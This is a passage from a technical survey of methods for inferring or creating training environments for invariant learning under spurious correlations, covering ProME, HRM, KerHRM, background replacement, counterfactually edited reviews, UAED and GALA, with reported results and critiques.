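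In its final stage, ProME uses group labels explicitly. It freezes several saved versions of the network, fits a new last layer to each using validation data, weighting every group equally, and keeps the version with the best worst-group accuracy on the same data. Its worst-group accuracy was 93.1% on Waterbirds, 89.3% on CelebA and 78.7% on CivilComments, averaging 87.0%. The next best average among methods that use validation labels in the same way was 83.9%. XRM with GroupDRO, which uses no group labels, averaged 83.1% in the same comparison.

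It is doubtful how much of this comes from the environments. A method called deep feature reweighting, which also refits the last layer on group-labelled validation data but infers no environments, reaches 92.9% on Waterbirds. Wang and colleagues' own control experiments on Waterbirds point the same way. They changed one element of ProME at a time and measured worst-group accuracy before and after refitting the last layer:

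| Version | Before refitting | After refitting |
|---|---|---|
| Margins from the network in training | 78.9% | 90.3% |
| Losses from the network in training, instead of margins | 81.2% | 91.6% |
| Margins from a separate, frozen network | 69.0% | 90.6% |
| No invariance penalty | 73.0% | 90.7% |

Before refitting, taking the margins from the network in training instead of a frozen reference model adds about ten points, and the penalty adds six. Both results support the method's main idea, although sorting by ordinary loss did slightly better than sorting by margins. After refitting, the differences nearly disappear, and the version without any penalty is as good as the full method. The labelled validation data account for most of the method's performance. When Wang and colleagues fitted the last layer on group-balanced training data instead, worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 92.5%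 to 73.8%, because the smallest training group has only 56 images.

ProME's lead is largest on CivilComments, but even there the refitted versions differed by only 0.34 points in a shortened experiment. Wang and colleagues copied the competing results from earlier papers, which used different networks and settings. Plain ERM's worst-group accuracy on CivilComments is 55.6% in Wang and colleagues' comparison, 61.6% in Creager and colleagues', and between 66.7% and 73.6% in Pezeshki and colleagues' runs, depending on whether group labels were available for tuning. These results for the baseline span 18 points, more than three times the 5.4-point gain that EIIL reported on the same dataset.

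## Splitting a dataset by clustering its examples

Splitting a dataset by a first model's mistakes works only if that model has come to rely on the spurious feature. Clustering methods instead look for groups of examples in which the inputs relate to the label in different ways. Finding environments that expose the spurious features requires knowing which features to suspect, which in turn requires environments. To get around this circularity, *Heterogeneous Risk Minimization* (Liu, Hu and colleagues, 2021) introduces HRM, a method that starts with a crude guess and improves the environments and the choice of suspect features in turn.

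They also argue that clustering could improve on recorded environments. In their example, a classifier has to tell cats from dogs in photographs signed by the photographer, Irma or Eric. In both recorded environments, 90% of the cats are in water and 90% of the dogs are on grass. Irma took 90% of the cat pictures in one environment and 10% in the other. Comparing the two environments shows that the signature is spurious, but the background looks stable. Separating the 90% of photographs with the usual background from the other 10% in each environment would show that the background is spurious too.

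### How the loop works

HRM assumes that the input is a list of separate features, such as the columns of a table, and that some of these are invariant and the rest spurious. It has four steps:

1. Put every feature on the list of suspects.
2. Sort the examples into K clusters by how the suspects relate to the label.
3. Treat the clusters as environments, and learn which features predict the label in the same way in all of them.
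4. Take those features off the list and return to step 2.

In step 2, each cluster j has its own model f_j, which predicts the label from the suspected features ψ. HRM fits the models by minimizing

−(1/N) · Σᵢ log Σⱼ qⱼ · hⱼ(ψᵢ, yᵢ)

Here N is the number of examples, qⱼ is the weight of cluster j, and hⱼ(ψ, y) is the density at y of a Gaussian centred on the prediction f_j(ψ), with variance σ². An example fits a cluster if that cluster's model predicts its label closely. Expectation-maximization, a standard procedure, alternates between dividing the examples among the clusters and refitting the models. Each example then goes to cluster j with a probability proportional to qⱼ · hⱼ. Two examples with very different inputs can end up in the same cluster if one model predicts both labels.

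Step 3 minimizes

average over e of Lᵉ(θ, M) + λ · trace(Varₑ(∇_θ Lᵉ))

M is a mask with a value between 0 and 1 for each feature, and θ contains the parameters of a predictor that uses only the masked input. Lᵉ is the predictor's loss in environment e, plus a small term for every feature that the mask lets through. The gradient ∇_θ Lᵉ shows how changing the predictor's parameters would affect Lᵉ. IRMv1 penalizes any nonzero gradient, whereas this penalty requires only that the environments' gradients agree. The new suspect features are those that the mask blocks, (1 − M) ⊙ X, where ⊙ multiplies feature by feature.

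Leaving out the invariant features helps because they make the environments harder to tell apart. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero for identical distributions, measures how much the label's distribution differs between environments. For the two training environments in Colored MNIST, it is 0.039 given shape and colour together, and 0.044 given colour alone. Liu and colleagues prove that leaving out the invariant features never reduces this divergence, under an assumption about how much those features help when a predictor moves from one environment to another.

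The theory does not establish when the loop should stop. If step 3 receives environments that expose every spurious feature, it finds the right features. If step 2 receives the right list of suspected spurious features, and the data include every relevant environment, some best-fitting partition exposes all the spurious features. The loop can therefore stay at the right answer once it gets there, but there is no proof that it will get there, and Liu and colleagues describe the convergence of their clustering as unsolved. The later kernel version runs for a preset number of rounds.

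### A test on simulated data

One experiment used linear regression with ten inputs. The target was a fixed function f of the stable inputs plus a little noise. Another input, v, had no influence on the target, but Liu and colleagues made it spuriously correlated with the target by selecting examples. In the first environment, they kept an example with probability 1.9^(−5·|f − v|), so one whose v was one unit away from f had a 4% chance of being kept. In the second, they favoured examples with v close to −f, but much more weakly, so one whose v was one unit away from −f had a 62% chance. A linear model cannot represent f exactly, because f includes a product of three inputs, so it can improve its fit by using v.

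The training set had 2,000 examples, 95% from the first environment and 5% from the second. There were ten test environments, in which v ranged from strongly following the target to strongly opposing it. Liu and colleagues report these errors, averaged over ten runs:

| Method | Average error | Worst error |
|---|---|---|
| ERM | 0.510 | 0.608 |
| EIIL | 0.507 | 0.613 |
| IRM with environment labels | 0.456 | 0.472 |
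| HRM, one round | 0.488 | 0.577 |
| HRM, full loop | 0.449 | 0.465 |

One round achieves only about a fifth of the full loop's reduction in the worst error, so revising the suspect features matters more than the first clustering. The gap is larger in a second simulation, where the spurious input is an effect of the target. The full loop's error stayed between 0.31 and 0.33 in all ten environments, while a single round's error was above 1 in each, worse than ERM. Better environments may explain HRM's small lead over IRM in the table, but so may HRM's feature selection or its different penalty.

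### Failure on a classification task

Lin and colleagues included HRM in their synthetic classification test, in which a spurious correlation changes halfway through the time period. HRM's accuracy was at chance in all six set-ups, between 49.9% and 50.1%. Its average and worst results were nearly the same, although the spurious feature agreed with the label 99.9% of the time in one test environment and 10% in another. A model that used this feature would have done much better in the first environment, and one that used the invariant feature would have scored well above 50% in both. HRM seems to have learned a model that used neither, such as one that always predicts the same label. Too strong a penalty could cause this, and so could clusters that mostly separate the two labels, since no feature looks stable across such a split.

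HRM does not fail on every task. On house prices, where the target is a number, its worst mean squared error was 0.57, compared with 0.67 for ERM and 0.48 for ZIN. When Lin and colleagues also gave HRM the year of construction, which ZIN used to split the data, HRM's average error fell from 0.46 to 0.42, but its worst error rose slightly.

### What the clustering assumes

Lin and colleagues point out that HRM assumes spurious relations differ more between the clusters than invariant ones do. The simulated regression was built to satisfy this assumption. The input v is positively correlated with the target in one source and negatively correlated with it in the other, while the stable inputs determine the target by the same formula in both.

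MCOLOR, the version of Colored MNIST in which colour is the feature to keep, violates it. If we code the labels as 0 and 1 and make σ very small, the best two clusters are those whose models predict their labels almost exactly. Every combination of shape and colour occurs with both labels, so for each combination one model must predict 0 and the other 1. The fit is best when one cluster is as large as possible, which puts the 85% of pictures whose colour matches the label in one cluster and the remaining 15% in the other.

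EIIL found this same partition from a colour-based model's mistakes, and like EIIL, HRM would keep shape. Colour would remain among the features suspected of being spurious, and the next round would produce the same clusters. This result is wrong for MCOLOR, where the clusters differ most in the invariant relation.

Modelling label probabilities instead of numbers would not solve the problem. Suppose a model allows two equally large clusters to have different rates at which colour matches the label. Rates of 80% and 90% fit the pool exactly as well as 75% and 95%, or 85% in both, because the objective depends only on their average. The clustering therefore cannot recover the original environments or show whether there was more than one.

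The assumption can also fail on photographs if annotators disagree about what counts as a cow, because the clusters may then separate the annotators.

### From columns to neural networks

HRM needs inputs that arrive already separated into features. Pixels do not, and learning a representation creates a further difficulty. As an invariant representation improves, it discards the features that differ between environments, which are the ones the clustering needs. Liu, Hu and colleagues (2021), in *Kernelized Heterogeneous Risk Minimization*, deal with this by keeping a separate description of the suspects. Their method, KerHRM, works as follows:

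1. Describe each example by the gradient of an untrained network's output with respect to all its weights. Theory says that training a very wide network is equivalent to linear regression on these gradients, known as neural tangent features.
2. Compress the gradients to the k directions that vary most across the data.
3. Cluster the examples by how the suspected part of this description relates to the label. At first, the whole description is suspect.
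4. Fit a linear predictor θ that minimizes the loss plus a penalty on differences between the clusters' gradients, much as in HRM.
5. Train the actual network with its ordinary loss plus a penalty for deviating from the direction of θ.
6. Remove from each example's description the part that lies along θ, and return to step 3.

Step 6 replaces HRM's list of suspects. If u is an example's compressed description, its suspected part becomes

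u − (⟨u, θ⟩ / ‖θ‖²) · θ

The inner product ⟨u, θ⟩ measures how far u extends in the direction of θ. The rest of u is everything the invariant predictor does not use, so the next clustering concentrates on it. The loop can therefore be applied to images, but it still forms clusters only from inputs and labels and depends on the same assumption.

### Clusters that differ only in appearance

Many clustering algorithms ignore the label and group examples with similar inputs. Given photographs, they might separate those taken by day from those taken at night. If grass predicts the label equally well in both clusters, comparing them cannot show that grass is a spurious feature, even though the clusters are easy to tell apart.

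Like ZIN's two conditions, HRM's definition of invariance uses the difference H(Y | Φ) − H(Y | Φ, E), where Y is the label, Φ the features and E the environment. For colour in Colored MNIST, this difference is 0.014 bits with the original environments and 0.610 bits if we split by whether colour matches the label. For grass, it would be zero if we split by day and night. Clustering on inputs can also do harm when the label affects some of those inputs, as happens when we split the digits into red and green.

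Cao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Data Augmentation under Covariate Shift*, checked whether the features reveal which environment an example belongs to. Their method generates extra training data for industrial sensor tables, and part of it penalizes differences in loss between environments. For each of four datasets, they calculated the mutual information between the environment and the single most informative feature. Mutual information is zero if one variable gives no clue to the other. They chose a minimum of 0.05 nats (about 0.07 bits).

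| Dataset | Source of the environments | Information in the best feature | Information in the label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scania trucks | clusters of a first classifier's errors | 0.396 | 0.000 |
| C-MAPSS jet engines | recorded operating conditions | 0.501 | 0.007 |
| Gas sensors | recorded batches over 36 months | 0.591 | 0.132 |
| MetroPT-3 | clusters of the inputs | 0.626 | 0.469 |

All four partitions pass easily. For MetroPT-3 this is almost guaranteed, because the algorithm computed the clusters from the inputs. The test makes sense if, as Cao and colleagues assume, the label depends on the inputs in the same way in every environment, because environments can then differ only if their inputs differ.

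The test can be misleading when a feature's relation to the label changes between environments. In both original environments of Colored MNIST, about half the pictures are red and about half show the digits 5 to 9. Neither colour nor shape alone helps predict the environment, so this partition would score close to zero, although IRM uses it successfully. Conversely, a split into day and night examples could pass the test and still be useless.

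Cao and colleagues also checked whether the environment is more informative about the true label than about an ordinary model's prediction. It never was, and they take this as a sign that the environments affect the label only through the inputs. Colored MNIST would also pass this check, since both labels are equally common in its two environments, so the check would miss an unstable relation between colour and label.

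They then varied the strength of the penalty. On the jet engines, with three clusters based on operating conditions, the typical error in predicting remaining life fell from 111.5 without the penalty to 107.6 at the best strength. Five runs at that strength averaged 108.7, with a standard deviation of about 1, so some improvement is likely. On MetroPT-3, the error fluctuated between 0.48 and 0.58 as the penalty grew, and results varied too much between runs to rank most of the settings.

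### When invariant features are not enough

Even a partition that exposed every spurious feature might not lead to the best predictor, because features that vary between environments can carry useful information. Diaz, Golland and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *Why Invariance is Not Enough for Biomedical Domain Generalization*, which is about segmentation, or outlining organs, vessels or tumours in three-dimensional scans. They assume that environment labels are missing, as they often are for clinical data, but do not try to infer them. They get their stable features from anatomix, a frozen network trained on synthetic scans to give similar outputs for different scanners and imaging methods.

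Their system, MaskGen, gives a segmentation model both these features and the original image. During training, it hides a random selection of the input channels, so the model cannot depend on the image alone. On the validation data of all six datasets, the stable features alone scored 0.5 to 5.9 points below the best combination on the Dice scale, where 100 means perfect overlap with the correct outline. When no channels were hidden during training, the combination did worse than the stable features alone on three of the six datasets.

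In the final tests on new hospitals, scan types or disease stages, MaskGen had an average rank of 1.5 among ten methods, and ERM had 8.0. MaskGen's largest gain over ERM was on blood vessels in the brain, where it scored 47.8 and ERM scored 24.6 after training on CT scans and testing on MRI.

Diaz and colleagues also prove that if the image contains information about the label beyond the stable features in every environment, the best predictor that uses both has a lower loss in each environment than the best one that uses stable features alone. But the best combined predictor may differ between environments, and fitting it to an environment requires labelled data. In Colored MNIST, for example, colour is informative at test time too, but only for a model that accounts for the reversed correlation. MaskGen's results therefore depend on how scans change between hospitals and machines, and its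 stable features depend on variation that the makers of anatomix had already simulated.

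## Creating new environments by altering or generating examples

Researchers can change a dataset's examples, rather than just split them, so that a feature they suspect of being spurious varies while the label stays the same. In Colored MNIST, we could copy every pooled training picture and colour each copy red or green at random. Colour matches the label in 85% of the originals and 50% of the copies, while shape matches it in 75% of both. An invariant method can then treat the originals and the copies as two environments. Ordinary training on the combined pictures may even be enough. Colour matches the label in only 67.5% of them, so a classifier does best by following shape whenever the two disagree.

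### Replacing the background

In *Noise or Signal*, Xiao, Engstrom and colleagues (2020) took images of nine broad classes, such as dogs, birds and vehicles, from ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They used an algorithm to cut out the objects, then pasted them onto backgrounds from other images. One version used backgrounds from the same class, another used backgrounds from random classes, and a third always used backgrounds from the next class on the list, so the background was consistently wrong.

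Ordinary networks relied heavily on backgrounds. Networks trained on images without the object still classified 40–50% of the original photographs correctly, compared with 11% for guessing. Networks trained on ordinary photographs of the nine classes were 13 to 22 percentage points less accurate when the background came from a random class than when it came from the same class as the object.

Training on the random-class version reduced this reliance. The resulting network was 17.3 percentage points more accurate than one trained on the original photographs when tested on random-class backgrounds, and 22.3 points more accurate on the consistently wrong ones, but it was less accurate on unaltered photographs. The ordinary networks had needed the background to classify about 35% of the unaltered photographs correctly.

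*Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations* (2022) reports that an ImageNet network relies less on the background after only its last layer is retrained on images whose backgrounds come from random classes. The network's features must already have described the objects well enough, so the last layer only had to weight them differently. Retraining helped only slightly on a test set that differs from ImageNet mainly in ways other than background, as one would expect.

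### Editing a text until its label changes

Opinion is harder to isolate in a film review than an object is in a photograph, so Kaushik, Hovy and Lipton (2019), in *Learning the Difference that Makes a Difference with Counterfactually-Augmented Data*, paid people to edit reviews by hand. The workers had to change each review's label, for example from negative to positive, while keeping the text coherent and avoiding unnecessary changes. This is the reverse of swapping an image's background, which keeps the label. One edit changed "worst" to "wildest" and a rating of 3 stars to 8.

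The original and revised reviews form two environments, and the relation between the label and any feature the workers left unchanged reverses from one to the other. If 70% of the original reviews containing the word "horror" are negative, then 70% of their revised versions are positive, so the word no longer predicts the label in the combined data. Words that express the verdict still predict the label, because the workers changed them along with it.

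The table gives accuracy in per cent for a Bi-LSTM, an older kind of language network, and for BERT:

| Training reviews | Bi-LSTM, original reviews | Bi-LSTM, revised reviews | BERT, original reviews | BERT, revised reviews |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,700 original | 79.3 | 55.7 | 87.4 | 82.2 |
| 1,700 revised | 62.5 | 89.1 | 80.4 | 90.8 |
| Both sets, 3,400 in total | 81.5 | 92.0 | 88.5 | 95.1 |
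| 3,400 original | 80.4 | 59.6 | 90.2 | 86.1 |

High scores on the revised reviews come partly from training on edits by the same workers, so tests on other kinds of text are better evidence. Kaushik and colleagues trained five types of model on each of the last two training sets and tested them on Amazon reviews, Yelp reviews and tweets. Models trained on the combined set did better in 14 of the 15 comparisons. For example, BERT's accuracy on the Amazon reviews rose from 80.0% to 85.1%.

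The edits must cover everything that makes a review positive or negative. *An Investigation of the (In)effectiveness of Counterfactually Augmented Data* (2021) shows in a simple model that ideal edits lead to the right predictor, but that this fails if editors change only some of the genuine features. If a worker replaces "terrible" with "wonderful" but leaves in "I walked out halfway through", that phrase now appears with both labels, and a model learns to ignore it. The paper also finds such incomplete edits in real datasets.

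### Known and unknown invariances

In the dialogue that ends their paper, Arjovsky and colleagues distinguish IRM from data augmentation. IRM is meant to discover unknown invariances, whereas augmentation enforces ones that the designer already knows. A designer who recolours digits at random has already decided that colour should not matter, and one who replaces backgrounds does nothing about lighting unless they think of that too. Human editors can work without a list of spurious features, but they need to recognise the genuine ones.

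If the decision is wrong, the altered data will not show it. In MCOLOR, colour is a cause of the label, so changing a picture's colour should often change its label, but the randomly recoloured copies keep the old one. These copies have the same distribution as those made from Colored MNIST, so training on them also favours shape, which is the wrong feature for MCOLOR.

Altering a feature can also do harm if it carries useful information without being a cause. Gao, Sagawa and colleagues (2023), in *Out-of-Domain Robustness via Targeted Augmentations*, studied this with camera traps. The exact arrangement of trees in front of a camera is a spurious clue, but the background also shows the habitat, and an elephant is much likelier in a Kenyan savanna than in a Guatemalan forest. The researchers pasted animals either onto any background or only onto backgrounds from cameras that had also photographed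 the same species. They did something similar with bird calls, mixing them into recordings from any region or only from the same region. The scores are macro F1, the F1 score averaged over species, for cameras and microphones not used in training:

| Augmentation | Camera traps | Bird calls |
|---|---|---|
| None | 30.2 | 27.8 |
| Any background or region | 34.7 | 33.7 |
| Matching backgrounds or region | 36.5 | 37.8 |

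Selective alteration works best, although indiscriminate alteration is still better than none. But choosing matching backgrounds requires knowing which camera took each picture, and choosing recordings requires knowing the region. A pooled dataset lacks this information.

Gao and colleagues also analyse a linear model in which some environment-dependent features are useful and others are spurious. Let V be the extra error from ignoring all of them. Randomizing all these features costs V however many environments there are. Without augmentation, the expected extra error is at least

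V · (1 − D/p)

where D is the number of training environments, p is the number of environment-dependent features, and D is smaller than p. Their simulations have 5 useful features and 500 spurious ones, so with 50 environments this lower bound is still 90% of V. If the designer randomizes only the spurious features, the extra error eventually shrinks roughly in proportion to (log D)/D, and the number of environments needed depends on the 5 useful features instead of all 505. Knowing what to alter can therefore replace many recorded environments.

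### Learning how to alter the examples

Matymov, Tran and Filippone (2025), in *Universal Adaptive Environment Discovery*, leave part of the design to the training procedure. In their method, UAED, the designer specifies a family of transformations with a parameter γ, such as a rotation angle or the rate at which colour disagrees with the label. Each value of γ turns the dataset into a different environment. UAED learns a probability distribution Π over γ together with the model f, by minimizing

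E[R_γ(f)] + η · penalty(f, Π) + β · KL(Π‖Π₀)

R_γ(f) is the loss on examples transformed with γ, averaged over values of γ drawn from Π. The penalty can come from IRM or another method that normally needs environments to be given. For IRM, it is the IRMv1 penalty averaged over Π. KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, and the last term keeps Π close to a distribution Π₀ fixed in advance. At each step, the procedure samples a few values of γ, updates Π while holding the model fixed, then updates the model while holding Π fixed.

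EIIL and ZIN look for the environments on which a model's penalty is largest. UAED's formula also minimizes over Π, so without its last term Π could shift towards environments that are easy for the model. Matymov and colleagues say that the environments learned on Colored MNIST maximize the IRM penalty, which doesn't match the formula, but one of their experiments matches it. When they removed the last term, the average rate of disagreement between colour and label fell from 35% to 20%, which makes colour a better predictor of the label, and accuracy fell from 72.3% to 67.5%.

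The method comes with a guarantee for losses between 0 and 1. Let G be the distribution of γ at test, and suppose KL(G‖Π) is at most ρ. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ,

average test loss ≤ average training loss + √[(KL(Q‖M) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n] + √(ρ/2)

Here n is the number of examples, M is a distribution over models and policies Π chosen before seeing the data, and Q is the one learned from the data. Both losses are also averaged over Q. The first square root accounts for the error from limited data, and the second accounts for the change in environments. If Π is uniform over five rotations and the test uses only one of them, ρ is ln 5 and the last term is 0.90, which makes the bound almost useless. If Π is a continuous distribution and the test uses a single value, as in Colored MNIST, ρ is infinite. The guarantee also doesn't cover changes outside the chosen family, and Matymov and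 colleagues call its connection to worst-case performance an open problem.

On Colored MNIST, UAED with the IRM penalty reached 72.3% at test, compared with 66.8% for ordinary IRM. The transformed pictures have an average disagreement of 35%, so colour matches the label in about 65% of them, compared with 75% for shape. Ordinary training on these pictures should already favour shape. The same applies to IRM with hand-picked disagreement rates of 20% and 80%, which scored 72.2%, because colour matches the label exactly half the time in that mixture. The invariance penalty may therefore contribute little to the gains.

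On Rotated MNIST, where digits appear at five angles, worst-case accuracy was 65.8% with ordinary IRM and 94.2% with UAED. But IRM trained on only two of the angles, while UAED learned to use all five, including the test angles.

On Waterbirds, UAED combined with GroupDRO had a worst-group accuracy of 87.8%, compared with 86.0% for GroupDRO with known groups. With a smaller network, both scored 78.0%. Matymov and colleagues present the method as working without predefined groups, but they decided when to stop training by worst-group accuracy on validation data, which requires group labels. They also tested it on PACS, which contains photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. The best version had an average accuracy of 85.25%, but they report no results for any competing method.

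### Generating graphs from a model's own guesses

UAED still needs someone to specify the kind of alteration. Some methods for graphs (networks of points and links, such as the atoms and bonds of a molecule) try to infer the alteration too. They split each graph into an estimated invariant part and an estimated spurious part. They then attach the estimated invariant part to another graph's estimated spurious part and keep the first graph's label. This is like swapping the backgrounds of images after a model has estimated which parts are background.

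Chen, Bian and colleagues, in *Does Invariant Graph Learning via Environment Augmentation Learn Invariance?*, show what happens if the guess is wrong. They describe an environment by two numbers, the rates at which the invariant and the spurious part disagree with the label. Colored MNIST's training environments would be (0.25, 0.2) and (0.25, 0.1), which pool into (0.25, 0.15). If the model mistakes each part for the other, the generated environment is (0.5, 0.15). The invariant part no longer predicts the label there, while the spurious part predicts it as well as in the pooled data, so the spurious part looks stable across the two.

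In another of their examples, a model cannot even use the strength of the correlations to guess which part is invariant. The environments (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3) pool into (0.2, 0.2), where each part matches the label 80% of the time. With environment labels, we could see that the first part's accuracy stays at 80% while the second's falls from 90% to 70%, but without them, swapping the two parts leaves the pool unchanged. A correct guess would generate (0.2, 0.5) and a wrong one (0.5, 0.2), and we could not tell from either result whether the guess was correct. Combining n graphs in all n² ways yields many more examples but no new information about the label.

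Chen and colleagues propose two assumptions:

- Variation sufficiency: for every spurious part, at least two training environments differ in how it relates to the label, while the invariant part's relation is the same in both.
- Variation consistency: whichever part is more strongly related to the label in one training environment is also more strongly related to it in the others.

Their formal version of the second assumption requires only that the two strengths differ within each environment. The environments (0.2, 0.1) and (0.2, 0.3) satisfy it, so the stricter version in their explanation is needed to exclude the tie.

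Their method, GALA, first trains an assistant model, usually by ERM, that tends to rely on spurious parts of the graphs. It then separates the graphs the assistant classifies correctly from those it gets wrong, much as EIIL does. The main model learns to extract a part of each graph so that the extracted parts are as similar as possible between graphs that have the same label but are on opposite sides of this split. In one illustration, graphs contain either a house-shaped or a ring-shaped pattern, and the house usually comes with a grid. If a house with a grid is on one side and a house with a hexagon is on the other, they share the house.

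Chen and colleagues prove that GALA finds the invariant part and say that their assumptions resolve Lin and colleagues' counterexample, but the two assumptions alone cannot resolve it. In their notation, MCOLOR has the environments (0.15, 0.2) and (0.15, 0.3). The invariant part is stronger than the spurious part in both, while the reverse is true in both Colored MNIST environments. Both datasets satisfy the two assumptions, but pooling each dataset's environments gives the same distribution. The theorem also needs its other conditions, which fix the size of the invariant part and require the assistant's split to have already separated the variation in the spurious parts.

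In the experiments, Chen and colleagues varied how strongly each part was related to the label. The table gives accuracy in per cent. GREA generates graphs by recombining parts, and CIGA is the earlier method that GALA extends.

| Strength of invariant part | Strength of spurious part | ERM | GREA | CIGA | GALA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.6 | 77.3 | 82.9 | 84.0 | 84.3 |
| 0.8 | 0.7 | 75.7 | 82.7 | 83.2 | 83.7 |
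| 0.8 | 0.9 | 51.4 | 50.3 | 57.9 | 76.4 |
| 0.7 | 0.9 | 42.7 | 39.0 | 43.6 | 72.5 |

GALA is clearly better when the spurious part is stronger, and it doesn't lose accuracy when the invariant part is. But the experiment doesn't include a pair of datasets like Colored MNIST and MCOLOR, which have the same strengths with the roles reversed.

On eight more realistic datasets, GALA scored highest every time and averaged 73.6, compared with 65.8 for ERM. Most of the difference comes from a graph version of Colored MNIST, where GALA scored 68.9 and ERM 21.6. On the other seven, which cover drug data and sentence sentiment, GALA's average gain was 2.2 points.

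### Collecting a new environment

Altering an example but keeping its label assumes that the label would not have changed. An experiment tests this assumption by changing the feature first and recording the label afterwards. Suppose we could set the colour at random before the label is determined. If shape is the cause, as in Colored MNIST, colour would match the label in 50% of the new examples. If colour is the cause, as in MCOLOR, it would still match in 85%. With 100 new examples, the typical sampling error is at most five percentage points, so we could clearly distinguish the two cases. Haavelmo contrasted designed experiments like this one with those that occur in nature.

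When researchers can't intervene, they can still collect data under a condition in which they expect the suspect relation to be different, such as photographs of cows on beaches. They can then treat the whole original pool as one environment and the new data as another, without having to recover the divisions within the pool. With many spurious features, one natural environment may not be enough. But a single environment in which neither background nor lighting is related to the animal would reveal both as spurious, along with any combination of the two.

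Adding a small, deliberately created environment to a large pool of examples can help considerably. Kaushik and colleagues trained models on 19,000 original film reviews, then added 1,700 revised ones. The Bi-LSTM's accuracy on revised reviews rose from 68.0% to 79.5%, and BERT's from 88.3% to 93.9%. Neither lost accuracy on the original reviews. The Bi-LSTM had reached 92.0% on revised reviews when trained on equal numbers of original and revised ones. Its accuracy was probably lower with the larger pool because 1,700 examples have little influence on an average over more than 20,000.

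These revisions took workers about five minutes per review. Kaushik and colleagues paid $0.65 for each revision and $0.15 for each check of a label. They spent $10,778.14 in total, which also covered a similar dataset of sentence pairs, or about 94 cents for each of the 11,504 revised examples they kept. They also inspected the reviews themselves, which took four weeks. Inferring a partition with a method like XRM is much cheaper because it takes only computing time. New data can cost far more than edited reviews if each label requires a biopsy, and altering an old X-ray cannot show what the biopsy would have found.

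However, a new sample doesn't have to be large enough to train on. Suppose ordinary training has produced a model that follows colour, and EIIL has produced one that follows shape. The two models would disagree on about 50 of 100 new pictures with random colours. If shape is the cause of the label, the shape model would be right on about 37 of those 50. If colour is the cause, the colour model would be right on about 42.
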